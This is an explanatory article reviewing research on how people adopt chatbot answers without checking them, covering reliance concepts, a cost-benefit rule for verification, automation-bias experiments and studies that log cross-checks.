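# Measuring whether people check language model answers before acting on them

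## What counts as adopting an answer unchecked

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the content is right or wrong. People often act on these answers without checking them. Researchers in human-computer interaction and the companies that run chatbots want to know how often that happens. Because they cannot observe people's thoughts, they infer it from behaviour, such as whether a person opened a source or how quickly they acted. This inference is unreliable because someone who skips a visible check may be careless, but may also know the subject well or have sensibly decided that a check was not worth the effort.

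A Spanish couple, Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid, asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa for Puerto Rico. It said no, which was technically true, as Republic World's *ChatGPT Said No Visa Needed* notes. But airline staff stopped them from boarding because they had no ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires from visitors who don't need a visa, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*. In *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, Ata quotes Caldass as saying, "I always do research, but I asked ChatGPT, and it said no."

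Someone with access to the chat could see the question and reply, when each was sent, any follow-up messages, and clicks on links if the company logs them. They could not see whether Caldass compared the reply with her memory of earlier trips, asked a friend, or opened a government website on another device. Judging by what she said afterwards, she probably did none of these, but the public heard from her only because the trip went wrong. The airline could see her booking and that a document was missing, but not the conversation.

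Doctors may not be able to tell whether a patient checked a language model's answer before acting on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His doctors could measure the bromide in his blood, but they had no access to his conversation log. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This makes his story plausible, but it doesn't establish what answer he read or whether he looked anything up before he ordered the bromide.

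### Trust, reliance and checking

Researchers often used questions about trust to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on advice from AI systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the observable effect of an answer on what a person decides. People can rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to. Agreement with a system does not establish reliance, since the person may have reached the same conclusion alone.

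Adoption means using a model's answer in a decision, a document or an action. It is easier to establish than reliance, because nobody has to work out what the person would have done without the answer. Both can be partial. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, pointed out that reliance on machines is often a matter of degree, and a chatbot user can use one paragraph of a reply and discard the rest.

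Overreliance means relying on a model more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior rather than a feeling. Most experimenters count it as accepting wrong answers, which is convenient but not quite the same thing. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) illustrates the difference with an example from Fok and Weld. A person who gets 60% of decisions right follows the advice of a system that gets 99.999% right, and this time the system is wrong. Judged by the outcome, the person overrelied, even though following the system was the right strategy.

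A check is any act of testing an answer, including silently comparing it with what one already knows. A cross-check uses a source other than the answer itself, such as a web page, a document or another model. Unchecked adoption means using an answer without checking it first, whether the answer is right or wrong. It only partly overlaps with overreliance, because a person can check a wrong answer, miss the error and overrely on it, or can use a correct answer without checking it.

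Counting silent comparison as a check makes checks harder to measure, but excluding it would misdescribe what people do. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), a study of students' use of language models, found that manual reasoning was the most common way of verifying output on individual assignments (69.9%), followed by running tests (54.6%). Only 28.1% cross-checked with a web search or documentation, and 12.2% did no verification. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. One of them verified only when answers "seem wrong or unclear to me", which means comparing each answer with something before deciding whether to look further. These are all self-reports, and people may overstate how much they check, but the ordering in the student study suggests that opening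 a web page is not the normal form of a check.

Some checks happen off-platform, where the measuring system cannot record them. A participant interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) described taking the model's information and going "somewhere else to verify it"; another opened several models together and compared the results. A log from any one of those chatbots would contain only a question and an answer. The same limit applies to large collections of logs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied accepting, checking and challenging in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's response to it, but someone who reads the answer, closes the window and acts on it leaves no response to study.

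Before chatbots, psychologists studying cockpits and industrial control rooms described automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory information, and automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that people assume is working. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that researchers had typically considered the two separately, and that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A failure to check can therefore reflect workload as much as attitude.

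That literature separates errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong automated suggestion, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. With a spell-checker, accepting a bad correction is commission and overlooking an unmarked misspelling is omission. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the literature usually treats overreliance as commission. The Puerto Rico case fits omission better, because the statement about the visa was true and the couple was harmed by the missing line about the ESTA.

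### Where the chain from doubt to decision breaks

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate steps in how people respond to a chatbot's answer. The review covers chatbots that give information on behalf of an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, and sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but inaccurate text. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources, and the review distinguishes attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. A person relies on a response if it affects their decision.

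Verification in this sense means cross-checking the answer. Silently comparing it with prior knowledge comes earlier and can prompt scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues use the term output-based scepticism for doubt that arises because the answer looks implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what the reader knows. Category-based scepticism comes from knowing that certain kinds of content, such as citations or policy terms, are error-prone or high-stakes, however good the particular answer looks.

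A person may never start to doubt an answer. Caldass had a short, plausible answer to a routine question, and apparently nothing about it made her want to do her usual research.

People may also doubt an answer and still accept it. A review by Blanchard and colleagues describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people worked with a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it was one of the habits that distinguished the people who overrelied more heavily. The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it without significantly reducing the influence of specific false claims. Doubt can also lead people to reject answers without checking them. One interviewee in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* stopped using language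 models to find research papers, reckoning that sifting out the fakes would take at least as long as finding real ones.

An attempted check can fail. A well-documented example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal made no finding on whether Moffatt opened it. That same day, Moffatt booked the outbound flight and phoned an Air Canada representative, who quoted about $380 for each flight. There was no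 evidence that the representative said whether a customer could apply for the reduced rate after travelling.

Was the phone call a check? It went to a second source on the same subject, and an observer counting cross-checks would probably count it. But Moffatt was asking how big the discount would be, so the call never tested the claim that turned out to be wrong. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable and noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it may not have been a language model. The case is useful because the evidence includes the answer, the action and part of what happened in between.)

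Finally, a person can check an answer, find an error, and use the answer anyway. For example, a student might look up a reference supplied by a chatbot, find that the article does not exist, and leave the sentence in because the essay is due in an hour. Counting cross-checks would make this student look diligent even though the false reference stayed in the essay.

### Right answers hide missing checks

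Whether a person checked and whether the answer was right are separate facts, which gives four combinations.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | The person confirms a correct answer and uses it. | The person catches the error, or checks and misses it. |
| **Unchecked** | The person uses a correct answer without having tested it. | The error passes straight into a decision, a document or an action. |

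Outcome measures score results, such as whether someone chose the right product or reached the right diagnosis. They can separate people who check from people who don't only when the model's answer is wrong. Even then the separation is imperfect, because someone who checks but misses the error makes the same mistake as someone who doesn't check. When the model's answer is right, both end up with the same correct result. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a person who never checks and a person who checks flawlessly will have identical outcomes on those 95 answers.

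Researchers more often use a table that crosses right and wrong answers with accepting and rejecting them. Passi and colleagues call accepting a correct answer "correct AI reliance", rejecting a correct answer "under-reliance", accepting a wrong answer "overreliance", and rejecting a wrong answer "correct self-reliance". Accepting a correct answer therefore counts as correct reliance whether or not the person checked it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that low verification combined with high reliance may signal overreliance even when the usual metrics show no problem. This combination isn't necessarily overreliance, because how much a person ought to check depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious an error would be.

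Agreement with a model does not show whether people checked its answers, so checking has to be measured directly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged participants' use of links and their own searches to verify a model's answers. The study varied how finely the interface marked the model's uncertainty, and the version that made participants agree with the AI more was not the one in which they verified less.

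Behavioural proxies are attempts to find the bottom row of the table directly. A proxy is a recordable behaviour that stands in for something nobody observed, and the ones in use for unchecked adoption fall into three families:

- Fewer cross-checks: a person who opens no sources and runs no searches after an answer is more likely to have adopted it unchecked.
- Shorter time to action: a very brief interval between an answer becoming available and the person using it leaves little room for a check.
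- Less deliberation: pasting whole paragraphs unchanged, for instance, suggests that the person gave the content little thought.

Silent checks are a problem for all of these proxies. An expert who recognises a correct answer in three seconds belongs in the top row, but a researcher using any of the proxies would probably put that expert in the bottom one. Someone who skips a check on a low-stakes answer from a reliable system does belong in the bottom row, so it would be a mistake to read that row as a list of failures.

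### What conversation changes

Most measures of reliance come from experiments in which a system offers a single label or recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it. These experiments require an answer that is plainly right or wrong and a moment when the person decides. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models often have neither.

A language model's answer can be partly correct. A user may accept its general direction but reject a factual claim in it, so what they adopt might be a topic, a sentence or a single word. Many tasks, such as career guidance or relationship advice, are open-ended and have no answer key. Conversations also run over many turns, and the model's suggestions shape how the user frames the next question, so it is hard to say when the user adopted anything. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user has relied on a model if they agree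 with its argument for an option but don't follow its recommendation. A count of accepted recommendations would record no reliance, although the argument may have changed how the person thinks about the choice.

They argue from the properties of the technology and concede that empirical evidence of overreliance on language models is thin, partly, they say, because valid ways to measure it are lacking. They may be right about the cause, but the size of the problem is still unknown. A real case supports their point about partly correct text. Caldass and Cid missed their flight, yet a grader who marked only the statement "no visa needed" would score ChatGPT's answer as correct and place them in the left-hand column of the table.

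Most existing experiments give little help with the unchecked row, even where the answers are easy to mark right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and tick the constructs each one examines. All 18 have a tick for reliance, six for verification and two for scepticism. No study has all three, so none followed the whole process from first doubt to final decision. The ticks also overstate what was measured, because studies more often tried to influence scepticism or verification than measured either directly. For example, an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues on choosing cars has a tick for scepticism, though its listed outcomes are the accuracy of the purchase decision and the depth of search.

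Researchers then tend to infer the missing steps from the last one. For example, if people relied less on wrong answers, researchers conclude that they became more sceptical. Satisfaction is an even worse guide, since participants in the car experiment reported a more satisfying experience with the language-model search tool even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that behaviour such as consulting sources, revising an answer or going back to the model repeatedly may show scepticism and verification more directly than final accuracy does.

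## How much checking would be enough

If a company finds that users open a source after one answer in ten, that rate may be too low, too high or about right. Someone who asks a chatbot for synonyms could sensibly check less often, and someone who asks it about drug doses should check far more often. A low rate is evidence of carelessness only if it falls below some standard for how much checking the situation called for.

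### When a check pays

The simplest standard compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss that the person avoids by catching it, and c the cost of the check, which is mostly time. Checking pays when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which rail ticket to buy, and the wrong ticket would cost £40 to replace. Looking up the rules takes three minutes, which costs £0.75 at £15 an hour. The rules are badly written, so the traveller would spot a mistake only 60% of the time. If 5% of such answers are wrong, checking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × £40 = £1.20 on average, so it is worthwhile. If 2% are wrong, it saves £0.48, less than the £0.75 it costs. But if the chatbot links straight to the relevant rule and halves that cost to about £0.38, checking is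 worthwhile even at 2%. The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), where c is the cost of checking, d is the chance of spotting a mistake and L is the cost of a wrong ticket. This is about 3.1% without the link and 1.6% with it.

The number of checks can therefore fall because models have improved. With c and d unchanged, a traveller who follows the rule will check any answer with more than £25 at stake when 5% of answers are wrong, but only answers with more than £62.50 at stake when 2% are. All the checks in between disappear, and someone watching the logs might report that users had become complacent. (They might be right if users had meanwhile moved on to harder questions, on which the new model is wrong as often as the old one was on easy ones.)

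In the rule, e is the chance that this answer is wrong given everything the person already knows about it, not the model's average error rate. It is therefore lower for an expert who has silently recognised the answer as right than for a novice reading the same words.

A check also has to be able to change what the person does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models, rather than people, problems in which they could pay to test a collaborator before depending on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and skipping the test in 32. A substantial share of the tests were worth nothing, because no result could have changed the next decision. In one scenario the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. Counting checks in that scenario would have made the seventh model look the least careful, although it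 was right to skip the test.

The rule leaves out what a person learns from checking that is useful later. Someone who checks ten answers about rail tickets gets a rough idea of how often the chatbot is wrong about them, which may be worth more than catching the errors. The rule also assumes that the person checking bears the loss. An employee who saves £0.75 of effort by forwarding an unchecked answer may cost a customer £40, so anyone using the rule has to decide whose losses L includes. Finally, the rule is based on averages, which suit small, repeated losses better than rare disasters. Someone who would be ruined by an error has reason to check even when the expected saving is less than the cost of checking.

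Real checks also vary in thoroughness. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses chains of language-model agents that pass work to one another, and derives the rule that a more thorough check is worth choosing only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. Suppose the traveller could raise the catch rate from 60% to 90% by also phoning the train company, at an extra cost of £1. At a 5% error rate, the call would save a further 0.05 × 0.3 × £40 = £0.60, which is less than it costs, so the traveller should only read the rules. The analysis also allows for the chance that an agent gets its own step wrong, which lowers the value of checking, because a correct answer is of little use to a traveller who then presses the wrong button on the ticket machine.

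A check can also do harm, because the traveller may misread the rules and throw out a correct answer. Let f be the chance that a check leads someone to reject a right answer, and R the loss when that happens. Checking then pays when

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × R

Suppose f is 5% and R is £10, because the traveller buys a more expensive ticket than necessary. At a 5% error rate, wrong rejections add 0.95 × 0.05 × £10, or about £0.48, to the cost of each check. This brings the total to about £1.23, which is more than the £1.20 the check saves. At a 2% error rate, wrong rejections alone cost £0.49 and the check saves £0.48, so even a free check would leave the traveller slightly worse off.

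*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), which works out the cost of automated checks on language-model agents, shows that checking lowers the share of errors among accepted answers only if wrong answers pass the check less often than right ones. In the ticket example, wrong answers pass 40% of the time and right ones 95%, so one check cuts the errors among accepted answers from 5% to about 2.2%. A person who approves well-written answers and rejects awkward ones might not meet even this minimum condition.

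### What operators looked at and what they needed to see

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, built a standard from the information a full check requires. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which was hidden until clicked and then stayed visible for 10 seconds. The researchers could therefore tell from the log which readings each student could have seen.

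For each fault, the researchers listed the readings that would verify the diagnosis. A student's score was the share of those readings the student opened before ordering the repair. Scores averaged 60% over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. Later the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, against 49% for those who missed it. The score therefore showed a difference between the students while the aid was still right, before their outcomes could. Only 23 students supplied data, but the difference was large.

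Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, a fifth had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 students went through a similar simulation. Eleven followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. The researchers questioned them straight afterwards, and four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. In the cost rule, d is therefore below 1 even for a check that looks complete in the log.

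In these studies, a low score counts as complacency. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to that kind of inference, arguing that operators are complacent only if they look at the machine less often than an optimal observer would. An optimal observer with several jobs to do won't watch a reliable machine all the time and will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure alone doesn't show complacency.

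Bahner and colleagues cite Moray for the idea of comparing operators with a normative model, a description of what they ought to do. Their model specifies which readings would verify a diagnosis, but not whether verifying it was worth the time. The students also had to record a value every minute and respond to a signal that appeared about once a minute. They had seen only correct diagnoses in training, although the researchers had warned them to cross-check. A score of 60% means that verification was incomplete, but not necessarily that the students checked too little.

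*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray asked for. It assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulator where one task is automated, and applies this to data from earlier experiments. People who worked with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they were complacent. This conclusion depends on the cost function, though. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under e × d × L people should check a more reliable machine less. The same person could therefore be checking enough by one defensible standard and not by another.

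The spacecraft score would be hard to apply to most chatbot answers, because somebody has to list in advance what a full check requires. Writing that list is easy for a visa question that one official page settles, laborious for a long reply with twenty factual claims, and impossible for advice on whether to leave a job. A chatbot user can also look things up anywhere, whereas the students could get their readings only by clicking inside the simulation.

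### Relying the right amount on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard for the final decision instead of the check. It begins with a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But when researchers sort decisions by whether the advice was right, they find that much of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

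One approach separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. It considers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and defines the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and uses all the available information perfectly. The rational baseline is the score from always or never following the AI, whichever is better. The rational benchmark is the score from making the best choice in each case. The gap between the two scores is the most that good judgement could add.

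In a hypothetical test, a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 90% of the 60 routine questions and 30% of the 40 obscure ones. A person who always follows the model gets 66 answers right, which is the baseline. A person who follows it only on the routine questions and keeps their own answers on the obscure ones gets 82 right, which is the benchmark.

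| | Routine questions on which they follow the model | Obscure questions on which they follow the model | Reliance level | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal** | 60 | 0 | 60% | 82 |
| **Ana** | 36 | 24 | 60% | 53 |
| **Ben** | 60 | 20 | 80% | 74 |

Ana follows the model exactly as often as she should, but she can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Her shortfall is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the gap between a person's score and the best score possible at the same reliance level. Ben follows the model too often, but he picks the best 80 questions to follow it on, so he has no discrimination loss. His shortfall is reliance loss, the gap between the best score possible at his reliance level and the benchmark. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 16 answers. Ben's reliance loss is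 8 answers, or 0.5. Ana's discrimination loss is about 29 answers, or 1.8, and she would have done better by always following the model.

The separation changed the reading of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal judgement could improve only slightly on always following it, so an experiment like that can hardly show whether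 people judge advice well.

If two users each check one answer in ten, the one who picks the answers most likely to be wrong will catch far more errors than the one who picks at random. People may need help choosing which answers to check, since participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones when the interface gave no sign of uncertainty.

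But the framework leaves out the cost c. The ideal decision-maker takes in all information at no cost, so a real person who sensibly saves effort will appear to fall short. Researchers also need to know what each person would have answered alone, and the person has to choose between two distinct answers, which is seldom possible with a page of chatbot advice. When nearly every case is unique, researchers can easily set the benchmark too high by giving the ideal decision-maker hindsight. Guo and colleagues used an upper bound of this kind in their reanalyses, and say that a more cautious estimate confirmed their conclusions.

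### Sensible economy and mistaken economy

Skipping a check is often reasonable because people have limited time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a quarter of the participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the expected consequences of an error. One of them was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. This is quite close to the cost rule, since the first condition concerns L and the other two concern e.

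A person can also follow the rule with the wrong numbers. Judging e by whether an answer seems odd works only if wrong answers tend to seem odd, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users can mistake a model's polished prose for reliability. Experience may not correct a bad estimate of e, because someone who never checks will notice only the errors that cause visible trouble.

Reichenbach and colleagues describe a cycle that could make this worse, in which correct advice raises trust, people put less effort into checking, nothing goes wrong, and so they check still less. Their data support only part of this. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but how much they checked did not change significantly. However, they were in an experiment and the researchers had told them always to cross-check, so people using a chatbot at home may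 behave differently.

In the ticket example without wrong rejections, a traveller who believes that e is 2% when it is really 5% skips a check worth £1.20 to save £0.75, losing £0.45 on average each time. A traveller can also misjudge d, and may skim the rules expecting to catch 60% of mistakes but catch only 30%. At a 5% error rate that check is worth £0.60, less than the £0.75 it costs, and it leaves the traveller overconfident. In a log, this traveller would look diligent, and the one who underestimated e would look the same as someone who skipped the check for good reasons.

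To tell these people apart, researchers need the real values of e, d, L and c, as well as what each person believes about them. They could take a random sample of the answers that people used without checking and have experts grade them. In the ticket example, where the break-even error rate is 3.1%, skipping the check was sensible on average if 1% of those answers were wrong, but a mistake if 6% were, however reasonable it felt. Telling a 2% error rate from a 5% one would take a few hundred graded answers. An average can also hide a few risky questions among many safe ones, so researchers would have to split the sample by type of question and by how much the users know. They can estimate d by planting errors and measuring the share of checkers who catch them. Asking people beforehand how often they think the model is wrong, and how likely they would be to notice, shows whether their beliefs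 match the measured rates.

Researchers could also vary the stakes or the effort checking takes, and measure how much people check. Someone who weighs that effort against the expected loss, even with wrong estimates, should check more when a mistake would cost £400 instead of £40, and more when a good link makes checking easy. Someone whose checking doesn't respond to either change is probably not weighing the two at all, unless they already check everything. If a person responds as expected but greatly underestimates e, telling them how often the model is wrong would probably help more than reminding them to be careful.

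## Counting cross-checks

Researchers counting how often people look up a chatbot's answers must first decide what counts as looking one up, whether to count answers or people, which answers to include in the total, and how to record what people did. These choices can change the result by tens of percentage points even when the behaviour is the same.

### What to count, and out of how many

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can open a link it cites, run a web search, ask another model, or challenge the chatbot in the same conversation. Challenging the chatbot is a check but not really a cross-check, because the same model is judging its own answer. Another model is a separate source, though it may draw on the same web pages and make the same mistake.

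Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded all four. In their experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The answer came with working links and was wrong on half the questions. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a "Web Search" button or go anywhere else they liked, and a browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they viewed. The same data give very different rates of checking:

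| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Answers after which the person wrote to the chatbot | 22% |
| Answers after which the person visited another AI source, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary | 22% |
| Answers after which the person opened a non-AI page | 55% |
| Answers after which the person did at least one of these | 72% |
| People who opened a non-AI page for every answer | 41% |
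| People who opened a non-AI page at least once | 68% |
| People who did any of these at least once | 87% |

This experiment could support both a company's claim that 87% of its users check answers and a critic's complaint that they look up only 55% of answers.

A chatbot company that counted only clicks on its chatbot's own links would have missed nearly all the checking. Those clicks made up 1% of visits to non-AI pages, or roughly 20 out of 2,000.

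Each of the six questions depended on a single fact, so checking the answer was the same as checking the claim. Ordinary replies are longer, and someone who opens one source for a reply with twenty claims may have tested one of them or all of them. Counting by answer records one check either way. Counting by claim would be more informative, but somebody has to split each reply into claims and decide which ones each source covers. That is a lot of work because, by one estimate that Yazan and colleagues cite, 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking.

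The rate of source clicks also depends on which answers are counted. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people eight answers each, half of them with sources, and analysed source clicks only for the answers with sources. Dividing by all eight answers would have halved the rate. Including answers without sources can also mislead anyone who tracks a product over time. Suppose a chatbot goes from citing sources in 20% of its answers to 60%, while the share of those answers for which users open a source falls from 30% to 15%. The share of all answers for which users open a source then rises from 6% to 9%, although users have become half as likely to open a source when one is available.

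Unchecked adoption should be measured as the share of used answers that people didn't check. In these experiments, participants had to choose an option every time, so researchers could at least see whether the choice matched the AI's. Outside experiments, people read many answers that they never use and have no need to check.

### What people report and what they click

The easiest way to record checks is to ask people what they used to reach their answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. 290 participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and the other 114 worked without it. After each question, participants ticked what they had based their final answer on, such as the AI's answer, the sources it linked to or their own internet search.

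Among people who saw the AI's answers without hedging, an estimated 19.1% of final answers drew on the person's own search, compared with 92.9% among people without the AI. The second group had no answer to check and were searching for one, so the difference does not measure how many checks the AI prevented.

The researchers also logged clicks on the AI's links, and these didn't match what people reported. Depending on the group, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64.2% to 71.6% of answers, but they clicked on a link for only 30.6% to 34.9%. Some may have exaggerated, and others seem to have meant something different by reading a source. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it, which is a weak check that a click log misses.

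Even these click rates are far higher than in Yazan and colleagues' study, where participants opened a cited link for at most about 2% of answers. The questions and participants differed, and Yazan's page also had a search button next to the chatbot, which participants may have preferred to the links.

The main estimates in the 2024 paper look even further apart, at 2.7% to 7.2% for clicks and 74.7% to 85.5% for self-reports. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions, and they describe roughly the middle person facing the middle question. If 35 people in 100 click on everything and the rest click on nothing, the average click rate is 35%, but the middle person never clicks. To compare click rates across papers, readers need to know whether each is an average or an estimate for the middle person.

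What appears to prompt a check can also depend on which record is used. When an answer began with words such as "I'm not sure", Kim and colleagues' participants reported running their own search more often (34.1% of the time, against 23.0% for the other answers the same group saw). Their link clicks did not change significantly, so a researcher with only the click log would have concluded that the hedging had no effect on checking.

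Yazan's participants also described themselves differently from how they behaved. Asked an open question about how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 said they always checked, 115 described checking under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. According to the logs, 82 opened a non-AI page for every answer, 54 for some answers and 63 for none. More than half of the participants therefore described themselves as selective, but only about a quarter behaved that way. Some may have been thinking of silent checks, which the logs could not record. Yazan and colleagues say that the self-descriptions align with the logs because both contain three groups, but the groups differ in size.

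Instead of relying on self-reports, researchers can add code to the experiment's page, but it records only what happens there. In a pilot, Yazan's search button led to DuckDuckGo Lite, a stripped-down search engine without AI summaries, and participants switched to Google. Code on the page would have missed those searches. The browser extension could follow people into other tabs, but not onto a phone or into a conversation with a colleague. It also recorded only that a page was open, not whether anyone read it.

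### Most people checked everything or nothing

Yazan's participants opened a non-AI page for an average of 3.3 of their six answers, but few people were close to that average. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened one for all six answers, 63 for none, and the remaining 54 for about three each. The 82 would not need a reminder to check, and a marker that highlights doubtful answers might not help people who never look anything up.

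However, a person with a 90% chance of checking each answer would check all six answers just over half the time, so some of the 82 would probably skip some checks in a longer experiment.

Participants were about as likely to check an answer by opening a non-AI page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of a check being anywhere from about 40% lower to 70% higher when the chatbot was right. Although the experiment had 1,194 answers, only the 54 participants who checked some answers and not others provide evidence about what prompts a check.

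General trust in chatbots did predict checking. Other things being equal, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher (a little over one point on a seven-point scale) had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a non-AI page. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, when people who had looked things up could already have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong. One participant who distrusted AI complained that the chatbots "were mostly wrong", which seems to refer to the experiment. Low trust may have led people to check, or checking may have lowered their trust. Asking about trust before the first question would have helped to separate the two, but it might have made people more wary.

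People with higher trust were also more likely to message the chatbot. The most trusting people therefore look more careful than everyone else if researchers count those messages as checks, but less careful if researchers count only outside pages.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether someone checks an answer depends on the person and not on the question, but their experiment supports this for only one kind of question. All six questions were obscure factual ones with the same tiny payment, so participants had no reason to take one more seriously than another. Someone who checked none of those answers might still check a more consequential one, such as a drug dose.

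### Why opening more pages did not mean more right answers

In Yazan's experiment, the number of non-AI pages people opened did not predict their accuracy, either when the chatbot was right or when it was wrong. If checks work, people who opened more pages should have given more correct answers.

The choice of questions is part of the explanation. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and these tended to be questions on which web sources disagree. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia and the chatbot's answer was Venezuela, but Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia. A participant who opened that page did cross-check the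 chatbot's answer, and had good reason to become more confident in it even though it was wrong.

The hardest question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, in France. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis without calling it a basic human right. To catch this error, participants had to find the right page and notice the legal distinction. The chance that a check catches an error, d in the previous section's cost rule, must have been low for questions like these.

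People may also have stopped looking too soon. They most often said they chose an answer because several sources agreed. Yazan and colleagues think that participants, who had read the chatbot's answer first, took a single page that agreed with it as enough confirmation. This is plausible, but the extension did not record the pages' content, so it cannot be confirmed from the logs.

A person may also open many pages because they are confused rather than careful. Someone who finds a clear answer on the first page stops there, while someone who finds contradictory sources keeps going. This can't be the whole explanation, because the results were the same when the researchers recorded only whether a person had opened any page.

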